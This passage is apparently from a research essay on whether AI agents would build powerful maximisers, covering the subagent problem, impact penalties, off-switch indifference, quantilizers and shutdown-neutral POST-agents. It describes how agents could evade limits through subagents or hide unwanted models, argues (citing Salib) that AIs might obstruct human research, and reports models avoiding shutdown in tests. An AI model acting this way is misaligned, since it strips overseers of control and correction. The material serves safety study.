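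Part of the difficulty is that the builder may be unable to write down everything it wants. It also can't predict or check every decision without doing the work it built the machine to avoid. It needs grounds for trusting the machine's choices without knowing what they will be, which Demski and Garrabrant call Vingean reflection. People do this with their own future selves. Somebody driving to a new city plans the route but not every step, and trusts that they will manage the rest. Similarly, the designers of a chess program can't say which move it will play next, but they can expect it to win.

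Chess designers can be confident because winning is exactly what they want from the program. Elsewhere, a builder often has to settle for a measure that usually correlates with what it wants. According to Goodhart's law, such a measure tends to become unreliable once somebody uses it as a target. The overrated plans that a plan-evaluation loop selects are a mild example. In a worse kind of failure, which Demski and Garrabrant call extremal, the measure works in ordinary conditions but fails in the unusual ones that a powerful search reaches.

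Suppose the island's builder wants healthy woodland and uses the number of trees as its measure. A weak optimiser plants more trees in the usual way, and the woodland improves. A powerful one finds that fifty stunted seedlings fit in the space of one grown tree, and covers the island with them. Tests on the weak version would have shown nothing wrong. Tests can also mislead because a machine that understands its situation might behave as its builder wishes until the builder can no longer stop it.

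If the builder rewards its machine by pressing a button, the machine's best plan may be to seize the button. A fairly good solution to this part of the problem is a plan-evaluation loop that judges plans by its present utility function. Such a loop has no incentive to seize the button, but it also has reason to keep any mistakes the builder made when writing that function.

### Why a builder that demands proof gets stuck

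A very cautious builder might insist on a proof that its successor was safe. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied whether agents that require such proofs "tile", meaning each can approve a successor of the same design, which can approve another, and so on, like identical tiles covering a floor.

Suppose the builder reasons from a fixed set of axioms. It wants to make a successor that uses the same axioms and acts only when it has proved that the action is safe. The builder then reasons as follows:

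1. It cannot list the successor's future actions, so it tries to prove that any action the successor takes will be safe.
2. It knows that the successor acts only on proofs. Whatever the successor does, the axioms will therefore prove that action safe.
3. To conclude that the action really is safe, the builder has to show, from the same axioms, that whatever they prove safe is safe.
4. Löb's theorem, which also trapped the agent choosing between $5 and $10, blocks this step. The axioms can show that a proof of an action's safety would make it safe only if they already prove the action safe.
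5. If the builder could complete step 3 for every action, it could therefore prove every action safe, including the dangerous ones. Its axioms would be worthless.

The Löbian obstacle is that the builder cannot approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does, even if the successor would be safe. The builder could avoid this by adopting an extra axiom, that the successor's axioms never prove anything false. But the successor lacks that axiom, so it can only approve a successor with weaker axioms than its own. Each generation would therefore have weaker axioms than the one before, even though the machines are supposed to be improving.

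An agent that trusts its future self without any reason runs into a different problem, the procrastination paradox. Suppose it has to press a button once, on any day it likes. Every day it assumes that it will press the button later, so it sees no harm in waiting, and it never presses the button.

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant could point to positive results only for limited kinds of agent, such as satisficers. There has been some progress since. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle does not affect agents that reason with probabilities. They also sketch basic results in which expected-utility maximisers keep their properties over time.

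So the Löbian obstacle does not stop a builder that will settle for being 99 per cent sure. People launch ships and appoint managers with less confidence than that. But the obstacle shows that a builder may be unable to be certain even about a successor that thinks just as it does. An agent with malleable values has a harder job when it builds a maximiser, because it has to judge a mind unlike its own.

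### How small errors can grow

Everitt and his colleagues proved that self-modification can be harmless, assuming that the agent always takes the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) dropped that assumption in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* and found that the result no longer holds.

In both papers, the agent acts on the world at each step and chooses the policy it will follow at the next step. Tětek and colleagues let it gain between 0 and 1 unit of utility per step. It also discounts the future, so a unit gained one step later counts as γ units now, where γ is less than 1. Its maximum total discounted utility is therefore 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1 ÷ (1 − γ), or 10 units if γ is 0.9.

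They consider four kinds of imperfection. The table shows the approximate worst-case loss from each when γ is 0.9 and ε, the size of the error, is 0.01. In the last row, the error is in γ itself.

| Imperfection | Worst-case loss | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Choices fall short of the best by up to ε | ε ÷ γ^(t−1) at step t, up to the maximum of 1 ÷ (1 − γ) | 0.01 of 10 units at step 1, 0.1 at step 23, 1 at step 45, all 10 from step 67 |
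| Utility function is wrong by up to ε per step | 2ε ÷ (1 − γ) | 0.2 of 10 units, at any step |
| Predicted probabilities are wrong by up to ε | 2 ÷ (1 − γ) − 2 ÷ (1 − γ(1 − ε)) | 1.65 of 10 units, at any step |
| Discounts the future too heavily | Depends on both discount factors | 87 of 100 units, at any step, if γ should have been 0.99 |

The loss grows only in the first row, because of discounting. Losing everything at step 67 counts as 10 × 0.9^66 at the first step, which is slightly less than 0.01. An agent whose choices may fall 0.01 short can therefore adopt a policy that will become useless at step 67. By then that policy controls the agent, so nothing in the agent will correct it. The collapse comes sooner if the agent discounts more heavily.

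The other three agents choose perfectly by their own mistaken standards, so they have no reason to adopt a policy that is worse by those standards. The ability to self-modify adds nothing to their worst-case losses, though these can be large from the start. For example, an agent with a discount factor γ of 0.9 values seven good steps followed by nothing at 5.2, and seven empty steps followed by good ones for ever at 4.8, so it prefers the first. With γ at 0.99, the values would be 6.8 and 93.2, and it would prefer the second.

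These are worst cases, and an agent's actual mistakes may be less harmful. The model also lets the agent make any change at any time, with nobody to correct it. Tětek and colleagues suspect that more realistic models would show similar growth, but they have not proved it. They also leave open whether an agent that knew about its own imperfections would be more reluctant to change itself.

The result applies only partly to building a separate machine. Tětek and colleagues mention influencing the development of a future AI as an indirect form of self-modification. In their model, though, the old policy stops when the new one starts, and the change has no other effect on the world. That fits a software agent that hands its work to a successor and shuts down, but not a builder that keeps running alongside its machine. Such a builder might be able to switch the machine off, or might have to compete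 with it for steel and computers. The arithmetic of discounting does carry over, because a builder can give just as little weight to what its machine will do in the distant future. But both proofs are about agents with a utility function. DragonGod's agents have malleable values instead, so the proofs do not show what would happen to those values.

### Salib's case against building

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, thinks that most AI systems able to improve themselves would have good reason not to. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, takes the standard argument that advanced AI endangers humans and puts an AI system in the humans' place. He calls this system AI1 and the more capable one it might create AI2. His argument has five main premises:

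1. A system can combine any level of capability with any goal, so AI2 might not share AI1's goals.
2. Almost any goal gives a capable system reason to gather resources and protect itself, so an AI2 with different goals would threaten AI1.
3. AI1 would find it about as hard to align AI2 with its goals as humans find it to align AI with theirs.
4. By the time AI1 can create AI2, it will probably understand the danger but not know how to remove it.
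5. AI systems that want to avoid improvement could cooperate to prevent it.

The first two premises are familiar from arguments about human safety, and Salib takes them as given. The third is less obvious, because AI1 seems to have an advantage over humans: its programmers wrote down the objective they trained it on, so AI1 could train AI2 on the same one. Salib replies that AI1 may not care about that objective. Suppose training rewarded AI1 for making paperclips, and AI1 learned to care about bending metal. AI1 then trains AI2 with the same rewards, but AI2 finds that casting paperclips is faster and learns to care about casting. AI2 makes more paperclips than AI1 did, but AI1 sees this as a waste of metal.

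Researchers have seen simple versions of this, which they call goal misgeneralisation. In one experiment that Salib describes, researchers trained an AI in a virtual world by rewarding it for opening chests, each of which required a key. During training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was useful. They then put the AI in a world with twice as many keys as chests, and it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest.

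This supports the third premise for an AI2 that learns its goals by training. It is weaker for a plan-evaluation loop, where the builder writes the utility function directly. The loop's parts may have learned unwanted habits, but training does not choose the function that scores the plans. Even a builder that began as a trained network might learn to make more transparent successors. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists this as one way AI systems might become able to change themselves freely, and predicts that they probably will once they can. AI1 would still need to know what it wanted before writing it down. Salib doubts it could learn this by inspecting its own network, since nobody yet knows how to read a network's goals.

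Several readers objected that an AI system could improve itself instead of making another. Salib, posting as petersalib, replied that the danger is the same either way, because an improved system with different goals will want to keep them. Demski and Garrabrant likewise see no deep difference between building a successor that shares one's goals and keeping one's own goals the same over time.

For the fourth premise, Salib considers the order in which AI systems might gain three abilities: improving themselves, recognising the danger of doing so, and aligning the improved system. He thinks recognising the danger is easiest and aligning the improved system is hardest. Most people can follow the argument that AI is dangerous, few can improve on the best existing AI, and nobody has solved alignment. If AI systems gain the abilities in that order, they will want to stop at about human level until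 they have solved alignment. Salib accepts that a system that solved alignment early would improve itself as far as it could. But he thinks an early solution is likely only if alignment is easier than it looks, in which case humans would probably solve it too.

Human AI developers show that recognising a danger does not always lead to avoiding it. Salib attributes their persistence largely to competition, and his fifth premise is that AI systems might cooperate better, for instance by letting each other read their code. (Whether competition would override a builder's caution is part of the question of how likely a maximiser is.) Today's systems do help to create their successors when asked, as Claude does in Anthropic's research. This shows that being able to explain the danger is not enough to make a system refuse. It is not strong evidence against Salib, because his argument is about systems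 that plan for goals of their own, and nobody has shown that Claude has goals its successors would threaten.

Salib also describes an earlier, unpublished paper by the economist Joshua Gans, which reaches a similar conclusion with formal models. Gans assumed that an AI could improve itself only by creating narrower systems that specialise in gaining power, and that it could not solve the alignment problem. Salib's argument needs neither assumption, and he considers both contestable. But an agent that builds a resource-gathering machine to get its nine paperclips closely resembles the one in Gans's model.

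### Builders that might go ahead

Salib's argument is strongest for a builder that judges the danger accurately, cares about the distant future and knows what it could lose, but many builders would not meet all three conditions.

A builder may understand the argument but underestimate the chance of losing control. With the earlier figures, a benefit of 5 and a possible loss of 90, building is worthwhile if that chance is below about 6 per cent. A builder that puts it at 2 per cent expects to lose 1.8 and goes ahead, but if the true chance is 20 per cent, the expected loss is 18. Salib treats recognising the danger as something a system either can or cannot do, but this builder recognised it and still made a bad decision. Such mistakes are likely if the builder bases its estimate on tests of a weaker version, because extremal failures appear only once the machine is powerful.

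A builder that discounts the future heavily might build the optimiser even with accurate estimates of the risk. If it discounts by 10 per cent a month, a loss of 90 in five years' time counts as 90 × 0.9^60, or about 0.16. It would build the optimiser for a benefit of 5 now, even if it were certain to lose control and suffer that loss after five years.

A system that expects to be switched off soon is in a similar position, even if it cares about the distant future. Salib notes that people tend to stop running old models when they have better ones, and he sees this as a further reason for AI systems to obstruct human research. But it could also be a reason to risk building an optimiser. If people are about to replace a system with one that does not share its goals, the system may consider the future it would get by not building little better than the one its own machine would create. If it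 values those futures at 12 and 10, it risks only 2 by building.

The agents that DragonGod describes may also lack a goal definite enough to pass on, because their values depend on context. Salib's AI1, by contrast, has a definite goal, bending metal, which a successor could share. Demski and Garrabrant compare a machine serving a confused agent to an adult trying to help a toddler achieve its goals. The adult can make the toddler seem to want almost anything by asking questions in the right way.

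The builder could tell the machine to serve whatever the builder comes to value, as one commenter on DragonGod's second post imagined. The machine would then have reason to change those values to ones that are easier to satisfy. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a system that aims to satisfy human preferences and might give people a drug that makes them want only the drug. Agents with malleable values are especially vulnerable because experience already changes what they want, and they may not notice the machine arranging their experiences.

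Such agents therefore have good reason not to hand everything to a powerful maximiser. An agent that cares only about paperclips has less reason to hold back, since it can state its goal briefly and check a successor against it more easily. Caution will tend to stop builders with complex values first, if it stops any. It does much less to deter anyone from building a narrow machine they can still correct.

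An agent might avoid this problem by copying itself exactly, since the copies would start with the same values, but Salib argues that they may still compete. If AI1 wants to maximise the metal that AI1 bends, a copy will want to maximise the metal that the copy bends. He thinks such goals will be common, since training usually rewards a system for what it does itself. But his own point about misgeneralisation makes this less certain. If AI1 did all the metal-bending in training, it could equally have learned to want bent metal, whoever bends it. Copies with that goal would have no reason to fight over it.

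Salib also warns that large groups often behave in ways that none of their members intended. If the copies have malleable values, different experiences will make those values diverge. After a year, a copy that has looked after the island's birds may want something different from one that has looked after its trees. An agent could limit this by running each copy briefly and then deleting it.

Copying an agent produces a maximiser only if the original was one. But a thousand copies can do far more research than one agent, and they could use that capacity to design and test a separate optimiser. This weakens Salib's prediction that progress will stall at about human level, because a system could greatly increase its capabilities by copying itself, without first creating a mind it has reason to fear.

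If the copies learned to align a maximiser with their own values, the builder would lose its main reason to stop. The machine might then be safe for its builder but dangerous for everyone else. If the copies did not learn this, a careful builder would refuse to make anything it could not contain, but a careless one might build it anyway. Suppose ten agents could each build a powerful optimiser. Eight study the problem, find they cannot solve it, and stop. The other two never study it, so they build without testing their machines properly or making sure they can switch them off. There are then two optimisers instead of ten, but each is more likely to escape control and pursue something that not even its builder wanted.

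## Whether an agent can be designed not to build a maximiser

Since a builder's own caution may fail, designers might want an agent that would not build a maximiser even if it thought the risk worth taking. The obvious approach is to restrict what the agent does, which Stuart Armstrong's *The subagent problem is really hard* (2015) explains is difficult because such a restriction does not bind the agent's subagents, meaning any agents that it creates or sets to work for its ends.

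A satisficer can meet its threshold by building a maximiser, and agents limited in other ways could build one too. An AI system allowed only a million processor cycles for a task could use 900,000 of them to write a second program with the same goal and no limit on cycles, and it would still have obeyed the rule. The same could happen with a limit on energy. A system kept on a sealed computer, where it can only answer questions, could use its answers to get somebody to build an unconfined copy while it stayed there itself.

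An off-switch does not solve the problem, because an agent's helpers may carry on after it stops, as Tyler noted. Armstrong thinks designers can get an AI to let people switch it off, but such an AI has no particular reason to want its subagents to allow this too, and an agent can further almost any goal by making subagents that share it.

### What counts as a subagent

Designers could add a rule against making subagents, but they would have to define "subagent". Armstrong asks whether a corporation, an employee, or a person the AI has seduced into helping would count. A thousand pieces of code that run on different computers and occasionally exchange messages might together be a subagent, even though no single piece looks like one. A definition broad enough to include all of these would also forbid ordinary acts such as hiring a plumber, and a narrower one would leave out the scattered code.

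The best definition Armstrong had found was that subagents plan and react to events. Subagents would divert a meteor heading for Earth, for example, so one could detect them by checking whether chance events still had large effects. But an AI that knew the definition could program its subagents not to react in the ways the definition specified.

In 2016 he tried measuring how much information a helper processes. In his example, an AI wants a paperclip that is behind one of 100 doors, and opening any door seals the others for ever. People are about to put the AI to sleep, and a few seconds later somebody will announce the correct door. The AI can program a simple robot to act for it. The robot has a 1 per cent chance of getting the paperclip if it guesses, and a 100 per cent chance if it processes the announcement. The gap between these figures indicates how much the robot's own information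 processing contributes, so designers might forbid robots that use the announcement but allow ones that guess.

Armstrong, who expected his definition to fail, then adds a guard who tries to keep the robot away from the doors. A robot with a neutron bomb can kill the guard without looking, one with a cannon has to aim, and an unarmed one has to bargain with the guard or trick them. The bomb requires the least thought, so a limit on information processing would favour it over talking to the guard.

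Even a small gap in a definition matters, because an agent with a reason to build a maximiser will look for it. Suppose the AI's influence must end if the AI stops existing. The AI could satisfy this rule by making powerful subagents that would carefully undo their work if anybody destroyed the AI, but would otherwise keep going.

A reader of the 2015 post suggested limiting an AI's ability to make subagents instead. Humans are capable but find it very hard to make subagents, so perhaps designers could keep an AI in the same position, for instance by hiding its code from it. The replies were that humans would be much better at making subagents if they could copy and edit their brains, and that once people have built one AI, there are many tools around for building others. Designers can still restrict a system to a short list of harmless outputs, but then it couldn't do most of the work that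 people now want AI agents to do.

### Penalties for gaining power

Designers could avoid having to define "subagent" by limiting how much the agent changes the world by any means. An impact penalty subtracts points from the agent's score for large changes. One promising version, attainable utility preservation, penalises the agent according to how much its ability to achieve a range of other goals has changed. An agent that can achieve many more goals today than it could yesterday has probably gained power.

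*Appendix*, Armstrong's 2020 post on how a subagent could become powerful, describes a robot in a long corridor. The robot earns a reward if any robot presses a blue button at the far end. Alcoves along the corridor contain glowing squares, and a robot that steps on one can teleport anywhere from then on. The designers don't want this to happen. They measure the robot's power by how soon it could press a red button that nobody can reach without teleporting.

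Suppose pressing the red button is worth 1 at the start and loses 10 per cent of its value with each move of delay. A robot two moves from a glowing square needs a third move to teleport, so its ability is 0.9³, or about 0.73. If it were one move closer, its ability would be 0.81. If the penalty for this change is heavy enough, the robot will zigzag down the corridor, always staying two moves from the nearest square.

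If the robot builds a second robot from nearby parts and stays where it is, its own ability is still 0.73. The second robot then steps into an alcove, gains the power to teleport, and presses the blue button. There is no penalty, because the formula measures only what the first robot could do. Even if the second robot has exactly the same goal, including the penalty, that penalty still refers to the first robot.

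Adding the second robot's abilities to the formula would require a way to recognise it as an agent. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, Armstrong replaces the second robot with a boulder that the first robot sets rolling towards the blue button. It makes no sense to ask what the boulder could achieve if it wanted to press the red button. But a mindless robot that can only go straight ahead is very like a boulder, so it is hard to define which objects count as agents.

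The penalty may even favour a more dangerous kind of helper, because the first robot avoids the penalty by building one that it cannot control. If the second robot took orders, the first could send it to the red button, and this would count as an increase in the first robot's power.

How much restraint remains depends on the comparison that the designers choose. Some versions compare each action with doing nothing at that moment. Once the helper is running, the first robot can do nothing for ever and never incur another penalty. The penalty therefore matters only up to the launch, and the robot can get around it by programming the helper to wait for two turns. Other versions compare the world with one in which the first robot had never acted, which turns a rule against having a power into a rule against using it. The helper may become able to press the red button, but it must not press it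 if that would make it easier for the first robot to gain the reward for doing so.

Penalties for losing power are harder to evade through subagents. *Subagents and impact measures*, which summarises Armstrong's results, concludes that subagents let an agent become stronger than the penalty allows, but not weaker. If the first robot gives its legs to a helper that ignores it, the robot can no longer get anywhere and is penalised. If the helper obeys, the robot has kept its power. These penalties can help stop an agent from destroying its options, but they do little to stop it from building a maximiser.

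These are small invented worlds, and a real penalty might cover thousands of abilities. A subagent would then have to leave all of them roughly unchanged. Armstrong accepts that this is difficult, but replies that a capable agent has far more ways to do it and only needs to reduce the penalty, not eliminate it. The penalty would still restrain an agent too limited to find such a design, so impact penalties are least dependable in the agents most able to build a strong maximiser. One commenter, who was writing a series on impact measures, called the gap between an agent's measured power and its actual power the main open problem in the field.

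### Indifference to the off-switch

Another family of designs tries to make the agent indifferent to being switched off, without limiting its power. Suppose the system that manages an island expects 100 trees if it carries on and 20 if people press its off-switch. Its designers add 80 trees to its score if people press the switch. It then expects a score of 100 either way, so it gains nothing by protecting the switch or by pressing it.

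This design can be reflectively consistent, because the system has no reason to remove the compensation. But it is not reflectively stable. If a separate planting machine would raise the expected number of trees to 150, the system gains by building it. Fitting the machine with an off-switch and making it indifferent to that switch would take time and plant no trees. The compensation applies only to the system's own switch, so the planting machine can be a plain maximiser that resists anybody who tries to stop it.

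In a discussion of one design of this type, a participant worried that the agent might create a maximiser and then switch itself off. Somebody proposed giving the agent a score of zero if it switched itself off. That removes one route, but the agent can still build the maximiser and keep running.

Designers noticed early that an off-switch was not enough. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) lists the four requirements that Nate Soares and colleagues set in 2015 for a "corrigible" agent, one that accepts correction. It should tolerate or assist people who try to change it or turn it off, not deceive them, tend to repair broken safety measures, and preserve people's ability to correct the system as it evolves. Indifference helps with the first requirement but gives the agent no reason to meet the last. Armstrong adds that an agent that merely accepts changes to its goals has no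 present desire to make subagents that would follow the changed goals.

### Choosing at random from the better plans

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer, which limits how hard an agent optimises. MIRI's announcement of her work, *New paper* (2015), illustrates the problem with an expected-utility maximiser that has to make money on the stock market and gives no weight to whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, which gives the probability that somebody harmless, such as a human trader, would follow each plan. It ranks the plans by expected utility, keeps the best ones that together make up 1 per cent of the probability, and picks one of them at random in proportion to its original probability.

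A 1 per cent quantilizer can make any plan at most 100 times as likely as it is under the base distribution. A rough version draws 100 plans from the base distribution and carries out the best one. It can carry out a given plan only if that plan is among the 100, and the chance of that is at most 100 times the plan's chance in a single draw. So if "build a maximiser" has a base probability of one in a million, the quantilizer has at most a one in ten thousand chance of choosing it.

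The bound has a great advantage over Armstrong's rules, because nobody has to define a subagent. It applies equally to a corporation, scattered code and a rolling boulder. But the one-in-a-million probability has to be the total for all the ways of building a maximiser. If there are a thousand ways, each with that probability, the total is one in a thousand, and the quantilizer could raise it to one in ten.

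The base distribution also has to come from people who rarely build optimisers. This is a reasonable assumption for stock traders. But in a laboratory where researchers train optimisers every week, one plan in fifty might be to train an optimiser. Multiplying 1/50 by 100 gives an upper bound of 2 on the probability, which rules out nothing, so the quantilizer could train one every time.

Repetition weakens the bound too. An agent that makes 10,000 independent choices, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of building a maximiser, has about a 63 per cent chance of building at least one. A trader following the base distribution would have about a 1 per cent chance over the same number of choices.

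If building a maximiser takes several steps, it matters whether the agent quantilizes whole plans or each step separately. Suppose it takes three steps, and at each one a person would take the necessary action 1 per cent of the time, so the probability of all three is 0.01³, or one in a million. If the agent chooses at random from the top 1 per cent of whole plans, its chance of completing the sequence is at most one in ten thousand. If it quantilizes each step, the necessary action may fill the top 1 per cent every time, in which case the agent is certain to complete the sequence. Designers would therefore prefer to quantilize whole plans, but the number of plans grows so fast with their length that this soon takes too much computation.

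Even for single choices, no one has a settled way to make a quantilizer by training. A participant in a discussion on Forethought's newsletter called this an open problem. One possible approach is to sample from a model of human behaviour, if the model is accurate and its makers have not already trained it to maximise something. The quantilizer would then do about as well as the best 1 per cent of what people do, which would be enough for many tasks but not for those that need superhuman results.

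### Aiming at a target

Heitzig's aspiration-based agents aim for a target instead of the highest possible total, and they don't start from human behaviour. An agent with a moderate target doesn't need to push anything to its limit, but it may do so anyway. For example, an agent asked to restore the Earth's average temperature to its pre-industrial level could choose at random between a plan that causes an ice age and one that causes runaway warming, with the odds set so that the expected temperature equals the target.

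Heitzig's safety criteria are meant to prevent choices like this, but simple criteria can have odd effects. In one example, an agent has a week to collect 14 apples and can harvest at most six a day. A criterion that penalises targets close to the limit of what is feasible makes it harvest as fast as it can for the first two days. A similar criterion that penalises extreme actions makes it wait four days and then rush. The researchers who develop these agents say that such criteria need to look further ahead.

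The same researchers acknowledge that an agent might get others to maximise for it. Giving the agent a target does not prevent this, just as giving Armstrong's agents a range did not. The researchers suggest that a rule against maximising would also have to forbid causing other agents to maximise, but they leave this outside their project for now. Anyone writing such a rule would have to decide whether the agent may hire an accountant to find the lowest possible tax bill.

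They also want designers to write the decision procedure by hand rather than let it emerge from training, so that people can check its properties. That is a sensible precaution for the agent itself, but a machine the agent built would run on whatever procedure the agent gave it.

### Agents with no preference about when they stop

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) also addresses the off-switch, but uses incomplete preferences instead of compensation. Compensation has to balance exactly. If an agent with complete preferences is indifferent between a short life with ten paperclips and a long one with ten, it will prefer the long one if it offers eleven, and may then resist shutdown.

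Thornley's agents have preferences only between same-length trajectories (POST). A trajectory is roughly a possible life of the agent, and two trajectories have the same length if the agent is shut down after the same number of steps in each. A POST-agent prefers a week with eleven paperclips to a week with ten. It has no preference between a week with ten and a year with a million, and improving either one would not create a preference. By "prefers", Thornley means only that the agent always chooses one option over the other. If it lacks a preference, it chooses at random.

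Thornley argues that such an agent need not choose at random between allowing shutdown and resisting it, because a competent agent is never certain how long it will last. Allowing shutdown might give it a 99 per cent chance of stopping now, and resisting a 1 per cent chance, but either choice leaves some chance of each possible lifespan. The agent is therefore choosing between different probabilities for the same set of lifespans.

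To show how it chooses, Thornley imagines an ice-cream shop that lets a wheel decide which flavour each customer gets. For a dollar, the seller will bias the wheel. A customer who has no preference among the flavours will keep the dollar. Likewise, an agent that has no preference among lengths will not pay to make some lengths more likely than others. Thornley calls this neutrality, and illustrates it with an agent that wants paperclips. Resisting shutdown takes effort that would have made one paperclip:

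| | If it stops after one step | If it stops after two steps | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip (90% chance) | 3 paperclips (10% chance) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 paperclips (10% chance) | 2 paperclips (90% chance) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximised the expected total number of paperclips would resist shutdown. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each length. Allowing shutdown is better by one paperclip in both cases, so the neutral agent always allows it, even though nobody has taught it to care about anything except paperclips.

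The argument works only if resisting shutdown takes time or energy that the agent could use for its goal. Thornley thinks it nearly always will. One exception is an agent that blocks shutdown by accident, because the most convenient place to build its paperclip factory is on top of its off-switch. People can guard against this by having several ways to switch the agent off.

POST-agents can still invest for the future. Suppose an agent can add $1 to its user's account now, or $3 at the next step if it is still running. Thornley extends neutrality so that the agent adds up the results for each possible run length with equal weight, however likely each length is. Over the shorter and longer runs, taking the dollar now gives 1 + 1 = 2 and waiting gives 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent waits. Such an agent acts like an expected-utility maximiser that is certain it cannot affect when it will stop.

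Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained game-playing agents and language models with a reward function that penalises repeatedly choosing trajectories of the same length. Thorstad reports that in simple grid games where agents collect coins, the agents learned to be nearly as neutral as possible between game lengths, while collecting close to the maximum number of coins for each length.

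Thorstad objects that neutral agents give up a lot. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short game, or two if it presses a button that makes the game longer. An ordinary agent presses the button and gets two, while a neutral agent picks a length at random and averages 1.5. If the long game offered 1,000 coins, the neutral agent would average 500.5, just over half of what it could have had. Thornley could reply that agents outside such games would not choose lengths at random, because they would never be certain of the length. But they would still refuse to give up anything for a longer life, even when their users wanted them to, so part of Thorstad's objection stands.

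### An agent that trains a model openly

Agents in the grid games had no way to build other agents. Thornley recognises that POST-agents might create agents that resist shutdown, and in an online discussion of his paper he conceded that it is hard to ensure that agents always prefer to create agents that people can shut down. He gives two reasons to worry less.

One of Thornley's reasons is that the easiest way to make a capable new agent is to copy oneself, and an exact copy of a neutral agent is also neutral. To make an equally capable agent that was not neutral, the original would probably have to train it and face the alignment problem that Salib describes. People could also watch for this one activity more easily than for every possible form of resistance. Thornley's other reason is that hiding the work takes effort. A neutral agent will not spend effort to make its own shutdown less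 likely, so it will probably build in the open, where people can intervene.

Both reasons are good ones for an agent that wants another general-purpose worker or a secret ally, but they are weaker for an agent that trains a new model as part of an ordinary job. Suppose a delivery company asks its POST-agent for a model to plan van routes. The agent could copy itself, but running a large general system for every van would be wasteful, so it trains a small existing model for the task instead. The agents in *PostTrainBench* already did this kind of work in ten hours. The small model has not been through the training that made the agent neutral, so it does not inherit that neutrality. Alignment is not much of a deterrent either, because the company can easily measure whether vans arrive on time.

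The agent could train the model to be neutral as well. Suppose this takes extra computing time, so that the finished model manages 930 deliveries a week instead of 950. The ordinary model makes more deliveries however long the agent itself lives. A neutral agent that cares about deliveries will therefore choose the ordinary model, by the same comparison that leads it to allow its own shutdown.

The agent also has no reason to hide what it is doing, since the company asked for it. People can therefore see the model, but they may not find anything to object to. For a route planner, there may be nothing wrong. But the company might next ask for a system to run its purchasing and hiring for years, with profit as the only measure of success. If training happened to produce a maximiser, a neutral agent would have built it openly while doing its job.

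Thornley's argument about secrecy is also weaker for subagents than for the agent itself. In the same discussion, he explained that an agent gains from hiding its behaviour only if this leads to a better result for some length of the agent's life. He expects this to be rare, because people who catch an agent misbehaving will usually shut it down. But if they catch it making an unwanted model, they may delete the model and keep the agent. Suppose a model would be worth 50 units to the agent if it survived. Its chance of surviving is 20 per cent if built openly and 80 per cent if hidden. Building it openly is then worth 10 units and hiding it is worth 40, minus the effort of hiding, for every length of the agent's life, so neutrality would not stop the agent from hiding it.

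Neutrality does stop the agent from building some helpers. It would not build one whose only use was to guard its off-switch, because it would be giving something up only to live longer. But a lack of preference about its own lifespan does not imply a lack of preference about the lifespan of a helper that does other work. If the agent also cares about what happens after its own shutdown, a helper that outlasts it is an advantage however long the agent itself lives.

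Designers could train a POST-agent so that, among lives of equal length, it prefers those in which every model it makes is also neutral. POST allows this, and the agent would then accept 930 deliveries instead of 950. But people would be relying on the agent having learned the right preference, and Thornley recommends POST as a third line of defence for when attempts to give agents the right preferences have failed.

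### Training an agent not to want to

An aversion to building uncontrolled maximisers would address the problem more directly than any of these designs. Thornley doubts that people can reliably train an agent to be averse to resisting shutdown, partly because what counts as resistance depends on complicated human preferences. What counts as building a maximiser is at least as complicated.

Thorstad is more hopeful about this kind of training. He points out that systems learn general concepts and apply them to new cases, so a model that refuses to steal an ordinary snake will probably refuse to steal a rare one too. Armstrong wanted a formal definition of a subagent that could be written into a program, but a language model with an ordinary grasp of the idea might see, much as an employee would, that founding a corporation to get around a limit defeats the purpose of the limit.

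Thorstad also thinks that an agent doesn't need a general aversion to an action, as long as it stops when people ask. His dog, for example, would rather eat what it finds on a walk, but drops it when told. An agent that cared about human preferences would also treat an urgent request as evidence that continuing might be disastrous. Such a request can stop an agent from launching a maximiser, but once the maximiser is running, the agent's willingness to obey may no longer be enough to stop it.

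The evidence on how well current systems respond to such requests is limited to requests about their own shutdown. Thorstad describes a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 models a series of mathematics problems and warned them that asking for the next one would shut them down. Three of the most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of trials. When the researchers told them to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that three leading models always complied once the instructions explained exactly how to comply. Clear instructions therefore made a great difference to these models, all from 2025 or earlier. But complying only required them to leave some problems unsolved, whereas an agent that refrains from building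 a maximiser may give up the best way to reach its goal.

A learned aversion to building a maximiser is most likely to fail in an agent with a strong reason to build one, because such an agent will search for cases that its training did not cover. The aversion should work better in an agent that searches less hard. For instance, a quantilizer that draws its plans from ordinary human conduct would seldom come across a strange plan that its aversion failed to recognise.

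## How likely it is that a maximiser is built

A design that prevents one agent from building a maximiser does not stop others from building one. The chance that a maximiser is built depends on how many people and AI systems could build one, what they would gain from it, and whether anyone would stop them.

Weak maximisers such as AlphaZero already exist. From here on, "maximiser" means a system that competently pursues a fixed function over states in the open world, and whether one will be built is an open question. Nobody has a sound way to estimate the probability as a single number, partly because a maximiser could come about in several ways and the evidence on each is different.

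### Four routes

People could design a maximiser on purpose to make money, and even people who fear maximisers may try to build one. In the discussion under *Contra "Strong Coherence"*, the participant whom DragonGod asked about the pill predicted that if AI either killed or saved humanity, that AI would be a maximiser. This participant thought the best hope was to build one with the right goal.

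AI systems that are not maximisers could also build one. AI systems already do much of the work of making new AI, so this route needs no new kind of builder. The commenter who first raised the possibility of building a maximiser asked this participant whether humans would be the ones to do it. The commenter expected weakly coherent AI systems to produce "strong optimization" before humans did, and thought the only useful thing humans could do was align those systems. But the commenter declined to say that this optimization would take the form of maximising utility.

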